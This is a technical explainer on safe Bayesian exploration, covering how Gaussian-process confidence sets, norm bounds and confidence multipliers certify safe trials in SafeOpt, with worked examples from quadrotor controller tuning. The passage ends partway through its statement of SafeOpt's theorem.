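# High-probability confidence sets as safety criteria in safe Bayesian exploration

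## The problem: learning by trial when a trial can do harm

Safe Bayesian exploration is a family of methods for learning about a real system by experiment while avoiding experiments that would damage it. Researchers have applied it to flying robots, industrial drives and electrical stimulation therapy for spinal cord injuries. The learner keeps a statistical model of the system, uses the model to identify experiments it can rely on to be safe, runs one, and updates the model with the result. Most of these methods belong to Bayesian optimization, the search for the best setting of a system when each evaluation is noisy and takes a lot of time or money. They add a confidence set, which is a set of functions, computed from the data, that contains the system's true behaviour throughout a run of experiments with a stated probability. The learner runs an experiment only if it would be safe under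 every function in the set.

### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned the position controller of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor drone, by flying it. The controller multiplies the drone's distance from its target position by one gain and its velocity by another, and the sum is the commanded pitch angle. Both gains could range from −0.6 to 0.1, and the team divided this range into 10,000 combinations. Positive gains are certain to crash the drone. The team knew one combination, (−0.4, −0.4), that flew stably but badly, and lowering the gains from there also led to instability. They had no model of the manufacturer's on-board software, so they had to fly each new pair of gains to find out how it behaved. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would have started at the corner where its model's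 predictions were most uncertain, (0.1, 0.1), where the controller is unstable.

A *trial* x in this example is a five-second flight with a chosen pair of gains, in which the drone must move one metre. The *safety function* f assigns a number to every trial, and a trial is safe when f(x) is at least the *threshold* h. Here h was zero, and f was a performance score built from tracking error and control effort and compared with the starting controller's cost. The score stands in for stability, since an unstable drone normally scores much worse over a long enough flight. The learner observes f(x) only through a *noisy measurement* y = f(x) + ε. The *seed set* contains the trials known to be safe before learning starts, here the single pair (−0.4, −0.4).

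Performance and safety need not be the same quantity. A controller with aggressive gains can have a low average tracking error and still overshoot the target or exceed the limits on the control inputs. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore measures safety with separate functions, such as the smallest distance between the robot and an obstacle along its path. If there are several such functions, a trial must meet the threshold for each one. One function is enough to explain the ideas.

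In the drone experiment, the noise came mostly from small differences in where the drone started and very little from the sensors, so it was real variation between flights. A pair of gains with f(x) slightly above h therefore counts as safe even though a particular flight with those gains may score below h. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) states a stricter requirement, which limits the noisy outcome of each experiment. The guarantees of SafeOpt, the algorithm the drone team adapted, apply to f(x) instead.

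### Why a safe trial proves nothing by itself

Suppose the drone has flown at (−0.4, −0.4) and a perfect instrument has reported f there exactly. Any function that agrees with this reading still agrees with it after its value at one other point is changed to something far below h. More flights do not help, because the change can always be made at a point where nobody has flown. Without some link between the values of f at different points, the data cannot certify a single trial beyond those already made. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), which introduced SafeOpt, calls the task without assumptions "hopeless", both for this reason and because a learner with no seed set does not know where to begin.

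The simplest link is a limit on how fast f can change. A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

for all pairs of trials, where d is the distance between them. As a picture, hang a cone with sides of slope L from any known point on the graph of f; the graph cannot dip below the cone. If f(x) = h + 1 and L = 20, every trial within a distance of 0.05 of x is safe. If the learner knows f(x) only to within an error e, the margin shrinks and the test becomes f(x) − e − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. Once the learner has measured a newly certified trial, it can use that trial as the base for the next step. Good settings on the far side of an unsafe strip stay out of reach however long the learner continues, because no chain of certified steps crosses the strip.

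A Lipschitz constant is a crude assumption because it allows f to decrease at the maximum rate everywhere and gives the learner no way to combine many noisy readings into a more precise estimate. Gaussian processes are better both at describing how f varies and at combining noisy readings.

### Gaussian processes and kernels

A *Gaussian process* (GP) is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. Before any data arrive, it describes roughly how large plausible functions are and how quickly they vary. Conditioning on measurements gives another GP, concentrated on functions that pass near the data. Its mean at x is the estimate of f(x), and its standard deviation at x measures the remaining uncertainty there.

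After t trials x₁, …, x_t with measurements collected in a vector **y**, and with the prior mean set to zero, the *posterior mean* μ and *posterior standard deviation* σ are

μ(x) = **k**(x)ᵀ (**K** + s²**I**)⁻¹ **y**

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − **k**(x)ᵀ (**K** + s²**I**)⁻¹ **k**(x)

The *kernel* k gives the prior covariance between the values of f at two points. The vector **k**(x) holds the covariances between x and each past trial, the matrix **K** holds those among the past trials, s² is the variance of the measurement noise, and **I** is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance is its prior value k(x, x) minus an amount that depends on how strongly x is related to the past trials. Since the readings **y** appear only in the first formula, a surprising measurement moves the estimate but does not widen the uncertainty around it if the kernel is fixed.

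A kernel is a measure of similarity, as Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*: it takes two inputs and returns a larger number the more alike they are. For the drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues chose a Matérn kernel, a common type that allows functions with some roughness:

k(x, x′) = κ² (1 + √3 r) exp(−√3 r), where r = d(x, x′) / l

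The constant κ is the prior standard deviation, the typical size of the function's values. The *length scale* l is the distance over which f can change substantially, so f varies more rapidly when l is small. The drone team set l to 0.05 for both gains and searched a square 0.7 wide. The correlation between the function's values at two points is 0.48 when they are one length scale apart and below 0.01 at four. The corner (0.1, 0.1) is about fourteen length scales from the starting gains, so a flight at the start has practically no effect on the model there. An algorithm that samples where uncertainty is highest therefore goes to that corner first.

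A small example shows how to use the formulas to judge neighbouring trials from one reading. The threshold is 0, the prior standard deviation is 1, the noise standard deviation is 0.1, and a single trial gives a reading of 2. The last column gives the posterior mean minus two posterior standard deviations, where the number two is chosen only for illustration.

| Distance from the trial, in length scales | Correlation | μ | σ | μ − 2σ |
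|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 1.55 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.88 | −0.80 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.99 | −1.70 |

The lower bound stays above the threshold out to about 0.6 of a length scale. Beyond that distance the mean is still positive, so the best guess is that the trials are safe, but the uncertainty is too large to rely on that guess. The certified distance is proportional to the length scale l, so doubling l doubles how far the learner will move based on the same reading, whether or not the real system is that smooth.

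### How irregular may the function be?

The formulas can be applied to any data, even data from a function that behaves nothing like the prior, so a guarantee needs an assumption about f itself. In this literature, the assumption is usually a bound on f's *RKHS norm*, its norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space of the kernel k. This space consists of sums of kernel functions with positive or negative weights, f = Σ αᵢ k(·, xᵢ), and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The norm grows as f gets larger or rougher.

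For example, with the Matérn kernel above and κ = 1, a function that equals 1 at two points one length scale apart can have a norm as low as 1.16, while a function that equals 1 at one point and −1 at the other needs a norm of at least 1.97. An upper limit B on the norm, called the *norm bound*, therefore rules out functions that fall too far over too short a distance. Sui and colleagues point out that, under a broad class of kernels, every function on a finite set of trials, such as the drone's 10,000 combinations, has a finite norm. On such a set, the assumption restricts the function only through the value of B.

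If the kernel is smooth enough, a norm bound also implies a Lipschitz constant. For the Matérn kernel above, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives L ≤ √3 · B · κ / l, so shorter length scales allow steeper functions. Some kernels, such as the Laplace kernel with its kink at distance zero, allow functions with unbounded slope. *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Fiedler, 2023) collects conditions under which a kernel's functions are Lipschitz.

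A norm bound and a GP prior are different assumptions, even when they share a kernel. The prior treats f as a random draw, while the norm bound treats f as fixed but unknown, so that only the data are random. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, stress that the probability in SafeOpt's guarantee is over the process that generates the data, as it is under a norm bound. The two assumptions can even be incompatible. Kanagawa and colleagues recount that when the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, a draw from a GP lies outside the RKHS of its own kernel with probability one, although under suitable conditions it lies inside a slightly larger space.

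The same monograph explains why a standard deviation computed from a prior is useful for a guarantee about a fixed function. If measurements are exact, σ(x) equals the largest error that the posterior mean can make at x for any function with norm 1. A function with norm at most B therefore lies within B · σ(x) of the mean at every point, with certainty. If measurements are noisy, the bound is more complicated and holds only with high probability.

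### How much failure is tolerable

In *safe* optimization every trial must be safe, whereas in *constrained* optimization only the final answer has to satisfy the constraint, and the learner may violate it along the way. An engineer who tunes a controller in simulation can use constrained optimization, since a simulated crash does no damage. Stenger and colleagues, who review 110 studies on control and robotics hardware, distinguish the two and complain that earlier surveys often conflate them.

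Other formulations tolerate some failures. One allows the learner a fixed number of violations during the run, called a budget. Another, learning with crash constraints, allows for trials that an operator stops early. The learner receives only the information that such a trial failed, not a score. Avoiding the bad region is hard in this setting because the learner has no measurement of how bad it is.

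A constrained optimizer tolerates some failures, so it can locate the edge of the safe region by stepping over it. A safe optimizer has to infer the edge from readings taken on the safe side, which makes it depend much more on its assumptions about f. The best setting overall may lie in a region that it cannot reach safely, so it can aim only for the best setting within reach of its seed set. In practice, the strict safety requirement is also relaxed when noise is unbounded, as Gaussian noise is. The methods then guarantee that all trials in the run will be safe, except with some small *failure probability* δ that applies to the run as a whole.

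### The unanimity rule

The Lipschitz test and the lower bound in the table both apply the *unanimity rule*. Each uses a set F of functions that might be the true one, and permits a trial x only if every function g in F meets the safety threshold there, g(x) ≥ h. All the difficulty lies in choosing F. If F contains the true function, the rule never permits an unsafe trial, but a larger F makes the rule more cautious.

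- A *version space* contains every function in the assumed class that is logically consistent with the data, and so has no error probability.
- A *posterior mass cutoff* replaces unanimity with a weighted vote, allowing a trial when the posterior probability that it is safe exceeds a set level, even if some functions that remain possible make it unsafe.
- A *confidence set* is computed from the data by a procedure that keeps the true function in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, over the noise.

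The confidence sets in this field come from work unrelated to safety. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009; published at ICML 2010) studies how to maximize an unknown function while losing as little reward as possible along the way. Its algorithm, GP-UCB, picks the trial with the highest upper bound μ(x) + βσ(x), where the multiplier β sets the width of the band around the mean. Proving that the losses stay small requires showing that this band contains the true function with high probability. The algorithm can sample anywhere, and a bad trial counts only as a loss to make up later.

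In 2015, Sui and colleagues used the lower edge of the same confidence band as a safety test. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, admits a trial only when the lower bound, extended to neighbouring points with a Lipschitz constant, stays above the safety threshold h. Later work has kept this approach but changed how it computes the bounds. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) adapts them to other kinds of noise, and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) derives them by another method. Both still start from a non-empty seed set and sample only trials that are safe with high probability.

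## What a confidence set promises, and how wide that makes it

The safety guarantee of SafeOpt and related algorithms follows from two premises. Let F_t be the set of functions that the learner treats as possible just before trial t, and let x_t be the input it chooses for that trial.

1. Coverage: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function f lies in F_t at every step of the run.
2. Unanimity: at every step, x_t is safe under every function in F_t.
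3. Conclusion: with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial in the run is unsafe.

The unanimity rule never permits an unsafe trial while the set contains f, so an unsafe trial can happen only in a run where the set excludes f at some step. Such runs have probability at most δ. This guarantee holds however the learner chooses among the trials that pass the test, whether it picks the most informative one, the most promising one or one at random.

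A programmer can check that the code enforces unanimity, but coverage is a claim about the physical system. It depends on assumptions about the kernel, the norm bound B and the noise, and the learner's own data cannot confirm any of them. A larger set makes the rule more cautious, so the set should be as small as possible while still containing f.

The argument includes the seed set as part of F_1. Sui and colleagues start SafeOpt with an interval of possible values at each trial, which is everything from h upwards at the seeds and all real numbers elsewhere, so only the seeds pass the unanimity test before the first measurement.

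### What δ covers

The probability is over the noise, with f fixed, so the guarantee describes many repetitions of the whole tuning session on the same drone. The noise differs each time, so the learner gets different readings, tests different gains and computes different sets. In at least a fraction 1 − δ of these sessions, the sets contain f from beginning to end. This holds for every f that satisfies the norm bound.

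δ is therefore a property of the procedure. With δ = 0.05, it does not follow that the next flight is safe with probability 0.95 given the readings so far. Once the readings are in, the set either contains f or it does not. The readings may even make it obvious that it does not, for instance if repeated flights at one pair of gains keep averaging far below the lower edge of the band.

The failure probability δ = 0.05 applies to the whole run, so on average at most one run in twenty contains any unsafe trial. If it applied to each trial separately, an engineer could expect up to five unsafe trials in a run of a hundred. The guarantee doesn't limit what happens in a failed run, where the learner may make many unsafe trials because its model is wrong about f. An engineer who tunes a hundred machines at δ = 0.05 can expect up to about five runs with unsafe trials.

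If a system has several safety functions, the probability that any of their bands fails must be at most δ. The simplest way to ensure this is to give each of the m functions a band with failure probability δ/m. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) instead treats the performance function and the safety function as two slices of one function on a larger domain, so one norm bound and one failure event cover both.

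When the assumptions hold, the rate of unsafe runs is at most δ and may be much lower, because f can leave the band without making the run unsafe. For example, f may rise above the upper edge, or fall below the lower edge at a point the learner never tries.

### Every trial and every moment at once

An ordinary 95 per cent interval covers one trial, chosen in advance, after a number of measurements also fixed in advance. The drone's learner meets neither condition, because it uses noisy data to decide where to go next. That is why the guarantee covers all 10,000 combinations at all times, even though the learner might fly only thirty of them and the broader guarantee requires wider intervals.

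Suppose 100 candidate settings all lie just below the threshold, and an engineer measures each one separately. Each lower bound has a 2.5 per cent chance of landing above the threshold, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92 per cent. A learner that tries every setting whose lower bound clears the threshold will then try exactly those settings that noise made look safe. In a GP the errors at neighbouring points are correlated, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

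Checking an interval repeatedly over time causes the same problem. If an interval around a running average has a 5 per cent chance of missing the true mean at any one check, it has about a 19 per cent chance of missing it at least once in the first ten checks. With a fixed multiplier and unlimited checks, it eventually misses with probability one.

Coverage must therefore take the form that Fiedler and colleagues set out:

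P( |f(x) − μ_t(x)| ≤ β_t σ_t(x) for all x and all t ≥ 1 ) ≥ 1 − δ

The words "for all" are inside the probability, so the stated probability is that the bounds hold simultaneously for every trial the learner could make and every time it could make it. The guarantee therefore applies however the learner selects its trials.

This strong form also lets the learner intersect the bands, since f lies in all of them at once. The learner can then keep the tightest bound it has had so far at each trial without increasing δ, as SafeOpt does. Similarly, Bottero and colleagues never remove a trial from the safe set once it has entered.

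### From a set of functions to one inequality

Checking infinitely many functions sounds impossible, but for a band it takes one subtraction. Let F contain every function g with |g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ βσ(z) at all trials z. The lowest value that any of them takes at x is μ(x) − βσ(x), and the lower edge of the band is itself a member of F. All members are therefore safe at x exactly when

μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h

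Bottero and colleagues define their safe set by this inequality, with h = 0. Sui and colleagues add a Lipschitz step but note that the confidence intervals can certify trials without it.

The set that the proofs actually construct is smaller than the band. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, write it as an ellipsoid of functions around the posterior mean. Measure the distance of a function g from the mean by

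D(g)² = ‖g − μ‖² + (1/λ) Σ (g(x_s) − μ(x_s))²

where ‖·‖ is the RKHS norm, the sum runs over past trials, and λ is the noise variance that the learner enters in the GP formulas. (λ takes the place of s² in the formulas for μ and σ.) A function is close to the mean if it nearly agrees with it at the past trials and if the difference between them is small and smooth elsewhere. The confidence set contains all g with D(g) ≤ β.

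The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects the ellipsoid to the band. As Srinivas and colleagues showed,

|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x) · D(g) for every x

The factor D(g) does not depend on x, so showing that D(f) stays below β is enough to prove coverage at all trials at once. At any given x, some function in the ellipsoid reaches the lower edge of the band, so testing a single trial gives the same result with either set. The band also contains ragged functions that the ellipsoid excludes, but these do not affect the test.

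### Information gain

The multiplier β has to grow as the learner tries more places, because each new place gives the noise another opportunity to mislead. The proofs measure this opportunity by the *information gain* of a set of trials,

½ ln det(**I** + **K**/λ)

where **K** is the matrix of prior covariances among them. Under the GP model, this is the mutual information between the readings and f, the amount by which the readings reduce uncertainty about the function. It also equals the sum of ½ ln(1 + σ²(x_s)/λ) over the trials, with each σ(x_s) computed just before that trial. A trial adds a lot if the model was uncertain there and little if it was not. With λ = 1 and a prior standard deviation of 1, ten repetitions of the same trial have an information gain of 1.2, and ten unrelated trials have one of 3.5.

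The *maximum information gain* γ_t is the largest information gain that any t trials could reach. Finding it exactly is computationally intractable in general, but Srinivas and colleagues show that repeatedly picking the trial with the largest σ achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the maximum. Dividing the gain from those trials by 0.63 therefore gives an upper bound on γ_t. Since σ does not depend on the readings, an engineer can compute this bound before running any experiment.

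How fast γ_t grows depends on the kernel. In *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020) proved that for the squared-exponential kernel, whose functions are very smooth, γ_t grows no faster than (ln t)^(d+1), where d is the number of parameters. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν, the bound is t^(d/(2ν+d)), up to logarithmic factors. The drone's kernel has ν = 3/2 and two parameters, so the exponent is 0.4, compared with 0.67 in the earlier analysis by Srinivas and colleagues.

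### Three multipliers

Srinivas and colleagues proved the first multiplier of this kind, and Sui and colleagues adopted it for SafeOpt:

β = √(2B² + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ))

Both papers use β for the square of this quantity and B for a limit on the squared norm. The proof requires noise that never exceeds a known limit, so SafeOpt's original theorem does not cover Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, even though the GP formulas treat the noise as Gaussian. Durand, Maillard and Pineau (2017) call the bound "quite loose" in *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization*.

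Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, replaced it with

β = B + R√(2(γ_(t−1) + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

R is the noise scale. The noise must be *sub-Gaussian*, which means that, given everything that has happened so far, it has mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Gaussian noise qualifies, and so does zero-mean noise confined to the range from −R to R. The bound no longer contains the factor 300 or the cubed logarithm. The extra 1 under the root is there because the theorem sets λ slightly above 1. According to Fiedler and colleagues, analyses of SafeOpt-type algorithms use this bound most often.

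A better bound already existed. It follows from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis, *Online Learning for Linearly Parametrized Control Problems* (2013), which, as Whitehouse and colleagues point out, the main papers on kernel methods for this problem did not cite:

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(**I** + **K**/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

This version works for any positive λ. It also replaces the maximum information gain, a worst case over all possible trials, with the gain from the trials the learner has made. The learner can compute this gain from the matrix **K** it already uses for μ and σ.

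Anyone implementing the formula should check that it takes the square root of the determinant alone, because two published versions do not. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* prints the last term as √(2 ln(det(**I** + **K**/λ)/δ)), which omits this root and so counts the log-determinant twice. The paper's next equation expands this to ln det − 2 ln δ, which is correct only if the root is included. Theorem 1 of Whitehouse and colleagues includes it, and dividing the radius in their Theorem 2 by √λ gives the multiplier above. The misprint does not compromise safety, because it makes the band wider than necessary. Corollary 1 of Whitehouse and colleagues makes the band too narrow, because it extends the root to 1/δ and so halves the term 2 ln(1/δ). A learner that used that version with δ = 0.05 would get the band for a failure probability of √0.05, or 22 per cent.

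### Why the noise stays within bounds

The proof of Abbasi-Yadkori's bound explains the shape of the formula. It begins by splitting the error of the posterior mean in two. One part would remain even with perfect readings, because the GP formulas pull the estimate towards zero, and it contributes at most B to D(f). The other part comes from the noise values **ε** in the readings. It contributes at most N/√λ, where

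N² = **ε**ᵀ **K**(**K** + λ**I**)⁻¹ **ε**

N is large when the noise happens to follow a pattern that is plausible for a function under the kernel. If all n trials are at the same place and the prior standard deviation is 1, N² is the square of the summed noise, divided by n + λ. The remaining step is to show that N stays small at all times, even though the learner chooses where to measure.

Imagine a gambler who suspects that the noise follows some function g. Before each reading the gambler bets on the noise at x_s, with a stake given by g(x_s), and holds a fortune of

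exp( Σ g(x_s)ε_s/R − ½ Σ g(x_s)² )

The fortune starts at 1. Because the noise averages zero and has Gaussian-like tails, no bet raises the expected fortune. A process with this property is called a *supermartingale*. The learner can use past readings in any way to choose x_s, because the noise at x_s arrives only after the choice. The bound therefore holds even when the learner picks its own data.

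Nobody knows in advance which g the noise will resemble, so the proof spreads the starting money over all of them, in proportion to a GP with kernel k/λ. The average fortune has a closed form:

M = exp(N²/2R²) / √det(**I** + **K**/λ)

It is still a supermartingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a process ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, so M < 1/δ holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Solving for N gives N² < R²(ln det(**I** + **K**/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)), which is the second part of the multiplier. The square root of the determinant comes from averaging over the Gaussian, so the derivation also settles the question of the misprint.

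Chowdhury and Gopalan believed that this averaging fails for infinite-dimensional function spaces, so they built a more complicated double average. Whitehouse and colleagues show that the simple version works. They apply the known finite-dimensional result to the first n coordinates of the function space and then let n grow.

This approach leaves limited room for further improvement. Whitehouse and colleagues cite a lower bound by Tor Lattimore showing that a factor of √γ cannot be removed from such inequalities in general. Tighter bounds are still possible when more is known about the noise. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) replaces the averaging method with an extension of Freedman's inequality, which Srinivas and colleagues used for their 2010 bound. The extension allows the limit on the accumulated variance to depend on the data.

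### What the formulas give in numbers

Take t = 10, δ = 0.05, R = 1, λ = 1 and B = 2. Suppose the upper bound on the maximum information gain is 5 and ln det(**I** + **K**) for the trials actually made is 4.

- The multiplier of Srinivas and colleagues is √(8 + 300 · 5 · 148.7), or about 472.
- Chowdhury and Gopalan's is 2 + √(2(5 + 1 + 3.0)), or about 6.2.
- Abbasi-Yadkori's is 2 + √(4 + 6.0), or about 5.2.

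With the misprinted determinant, the last figure would be 5.7.

A band of 472 standard deviations is useless in practice. Suppose the prior standard deviation is 1, the learner keeps measuring the same trial, and the posterior mean there is 1 above the threshold. After n measurements, the posterior standard deviation σ is 1/√(n + 1). With Abbasi-Yadkori's multiplier, which rises slowly as data accumulate, the lower bound clears the threshold after about 25 measurements. With Chowdhury and Gopalan's, it takes about 38 if the ceiling on the information gain stays at 5. Under the same condition, it takes more than ten million with the multiplier in SafeOpt's theorem.

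Unsurprisingly, practitioners have not used it. Fiedler and colleagues write that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants used a heuristic multiplier, and they infer that the experiments in the original SafeOpt paper did too. A common choice is two standard deviations, but Abbasi-Yadkori's formula always gives more than that when δ = 0.05 and λ = R², because the term √(2 ln(1/δ)) is 2.45 before accounting for B or the data.

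Shrinking the band began as a reasonable way to improve GP-UCB. Srinivas and colleagues reported that the algorithm did better on synthetic functions when they took a related multiplier, meant for functions drawn from the prior, and divided its square by five. A band that is too narrow reduces GP-UCB's reward somewhat, but in a safe learner it removes the proof of coverage and can lead to unsafe trials.

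### One exact observation

A single exact measurement is enough to see what the norm bound does. Let x be a single number, let the kernel be k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), and let the threshold be h = 0. The learner measures f(0) = 1 without noise. Writing k for k(x, 0), the GP formulas give

μ(x) = k and σ(x) = √(1 − k²)

The unanimity rule certifies x when k ≥ β√(1 − k²). Both sides are non-negative, so squaring gives k² ≥ β²/(1 + β²). Since k² = exp(−x²), taking logarithms gives

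|x| ≤ √(ln(1 + 1/β²))

With no noise, β = B is valid with certainty, but the measurement allows a smaller multiplier. The posterior mean has norm 1, the smallest of any function that equals 1 at zero. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (Lahr, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) recovers the classical result that the squared norm of the function's difference from the mean is at most B² minus the mean's squared norm, so β = √(B² − 1) here.

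| Choice of multiplier | β | Certified distance from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm bound B = 2 | 1.73 | 0.536 |
| Fixed at 2 | 2 | 0.472 |
| Fixed at 3 | 3 | 0.325 |
| Norm bound B = 5 | 4.90 | 0.202 |

The certified distances for the two norm bounds are the largest that any method could certify from the reading and the bound alone. For B = 2, a function with norm 2 equals 1 at zero and falls to the threshold at 0.536, and a learner with only that information cannot rule it out. The cone test, using a Lipschitz constant derived from the same norm bound (L = B for this kernel), certifies slightly shorter distances, 0.5 for B = 2 and 0.2 for B = 5.

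Raising B from 2 to 5 reduces the certified distance by more than half, even though the reading is the same and f may be very smooth. With B = 1, only f(x) = exp(−x²/2) fits the reading, and the rule certifies the entire line. Choosing a fixed multiplier β implicitly sets a norm bound. In this example, β = 2 corresponds to B = √5, or about 2.24. If the true norm were 5, f could be as low as −1.3 at the edge of the region that β = 2 certifies.

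Noise makes the certified region even smaller. Suppose the reading is again 1 but carries zero-mean noise that never exceeds 0.1 in size. With R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and B = 2, Abbasi-Yadkori's multiplier is 5.3, and the certified distance falls from 0.536 to 0.159. But the noise limit directly implies that f(0) is at least 0.9, which lets a learner certify a distance of 0.476 with no failure probability.

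Lahr and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger numerical test. They generated random functions with norm 1 and added noise that never exceeded 0.01. They compared a band computed from the norm bound and a limit on the total squared noise with Abbasi-Yadkori's band at 99 per cent. They cite the misprinted formula for Abbasi-Yadkori's band, so their version of it may be somewhat too wide. With few measurements, the band from the noise limit was much narrower. It eventually stopped improving because a worst-case limit does not account for noise averaging out over repeated readings, and Abbasi-Yadkori's band became the narrower of the two as data accumulated. That advantage depends on the noise having zero mean, because if the sensor has a constant bias, Abbasi-Yadkori's band keeps shrinking around the wrong function.

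## How the safe set grows: SafeOpt and its successors

SafeOpt uses a single selection rule to choose trials that enlarge the safe set and find good settings inside it. A useful learner has to do both, because one that only repeated its seed trial would satisfy the unanimity rule but learn almost nothing.

### One round of SafeOpt

The algorithm of Sui and colleagues starts with a finite list of possible trials, a kernel, a Lipschitz constant L, the threshold h and the seed set, then repeats five steps.

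1. For each trial x, compute the new interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) and keep only the part that lies inside all earlier intervals. Call its ends l(x) and u(x), and its width w(x).
2. Update the safe set S. A trial x′ belongs to S if l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x that was already in S.
3. Find the *possible maximizers*, the trials in S whose upper bound u is at least as high as the best lower bound in S. No other trial in S can be the best one.
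4. Find the *possible expanders*, the trials x in S with u(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one x′ outside S. If f(x) turned out to be as high as the interval allows, x would certify a new trial.
5. Among the possible maximizers and expanders, run the trial with the largest width w, and update the GP with the reading.

Because the intervals only shrink, a trial never leaves the safe set. The set often stays the same for several rounds while the lists of candidates get shorter, though the lists can get longer again when the set grows. The learner may stop at any time and return the trial in S with the highest lower bound.

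### Three rounds on a row of eight settings

Suppose a machine has eight settings in a row, one step apart, with h = 0 and L = 1 per step. Setting 1 is the seed. The true values of f, which the learner does not know, are 1.6, 2.5, 1.7, 0.8, 0.3, 1.2, 2.1 and 3.0, so every setting is safe. For simplicity, each reading happens to equal the true value. The GP has a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of two steps, a prior standard deviation of 2 and a noise standard deviation of 0.2, and the multiplier is fixed at 2. The table shows the intersected intervals for the first five settings.

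| Setting | Before trial 2 | Before trial 3 | Before trial 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19 to 1.98 | 1.23 to 1.98 | 1.26 to 1.98 |
| 2 | −0.52 to 3.31 | 2.06 to 2.85 | 2.06 to 2.80 |
| 3 | −2.23 to 4.15 | 1.23 to 3.95 | 1.47 to 2.62 |
| 4 | −3.27 to 4.30 | −0.71 to 4.30 | 0.43 to 1.22 |
| 5 | −3.75 to 4.18 | −2.42 to 4.18 | −1.74 to 1.20 |

Only setting 1 is available for the first trial, and the reading there is 1.6. Its lower bound of 1.19 is enough to certify a setting one step away but not two, so setting 2 joins the safe set. Setting 2's own lower bound is negative, so its certification relies entirely on L. Setting 2 has by far the wider interval, so the learner tries it next.

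The reading of 2.5 raises the lower bound there to 2.06, which certifies settings 3 and 4 at once. Setting 1 is no longer a candidate because its upper bound of 1.98 is too low for it to be the best setting or to certify anything new. Setting 4 now has the widest interval in the safe set, so the learner samples it next without first sampling setting 3.

The measurement at setting 4 is 0.8, and the safe set does not grow. Setting 4 now has an upper bound of 1.22, so it can no longer be the best, but the algorithm could still use it to certify setting 5 if setting 4's true value were at least 1. Setting 3 is both a possible maximizer and a possible expander, and the algorithm measures it next because it has the widest interval of the candidates.

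Further readings will show that f(4) is below 1, and then no setting in the safe set can certify setting 5 as safe. The learner ends with setting 2, where f is 2.5. It never reaches setting 8, where f is 3.0, even though no setting in between is unsafe.

### The best reachable point

Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best trial that a learner could reach safely from its seeds. They define a *reachability operator*, which takes a set of trials S and adds everything that the learner could certify after measuring f on S to within an error ε:

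R_ε(S) = S ∪ { x′ : f(x) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in S }

Applying the operator repeatedly to the seed set S₀ until the set stops changing gives the *reachable set* R̄_ε(S₀). The benchmark f*_ε is the highest value of f on this set. In the example, the reachable set for ε = 0 consists of settings 1 to 4, and the benchmark is 2.5. For ε = 0.7, the set contains only setting 1, because 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9 is less than the 1 needed for a step, so the benchmark falls to 1.6.

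The global best would be an unfair target because a learner that knows f only to within ε, and relies on L to generalize, cannot rule out that the trials outside R̄_ε(S₀) are unsafe. But the reachable set depends on how the learner generalizes, so the best reachable trial can differ between algorithms. For example, a norm bound can certify trials that the cone test misses. Bottero and colleagues define reachability without L. A trial is reachable in one step if it is certified by every GP posterior whose band contains the true safety function and whose uncertainty on the current safe set is at most ε.

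An engineer who knows a safe setting on the far side of an unsafe gap can add it to the seed set, and SafeOpt will then explore both parts of the safe region. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Castell Blasco and Bouton, 2026) reaches other parts by using data from a similar system. In its simulations of mobile-phone antenna tuning, the learner's model starts with ten data points from the antenna that behaves most like the new one. In one run, this produced three separate safe regions. But the borrowed points describe a different function, so the usual proof of coverage does not apply to them, and the algorithm could certify an unsafe setting if the match is misleading. GoSafe, an algorithm for systems whose state changes over time, crosses gaps by keeping a safe backup controller ready.

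### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 of Sui and colleagues assumes that f satisfies the norm bound and has Lipschitz constant L, that the noise has mean zero and a known limit, and that every seed is safe. If β follows their formula, then with probability at least 1 − δ both of these statements hold:

- Every trial x_t in the run is safe, f(x_t) ≥ h.
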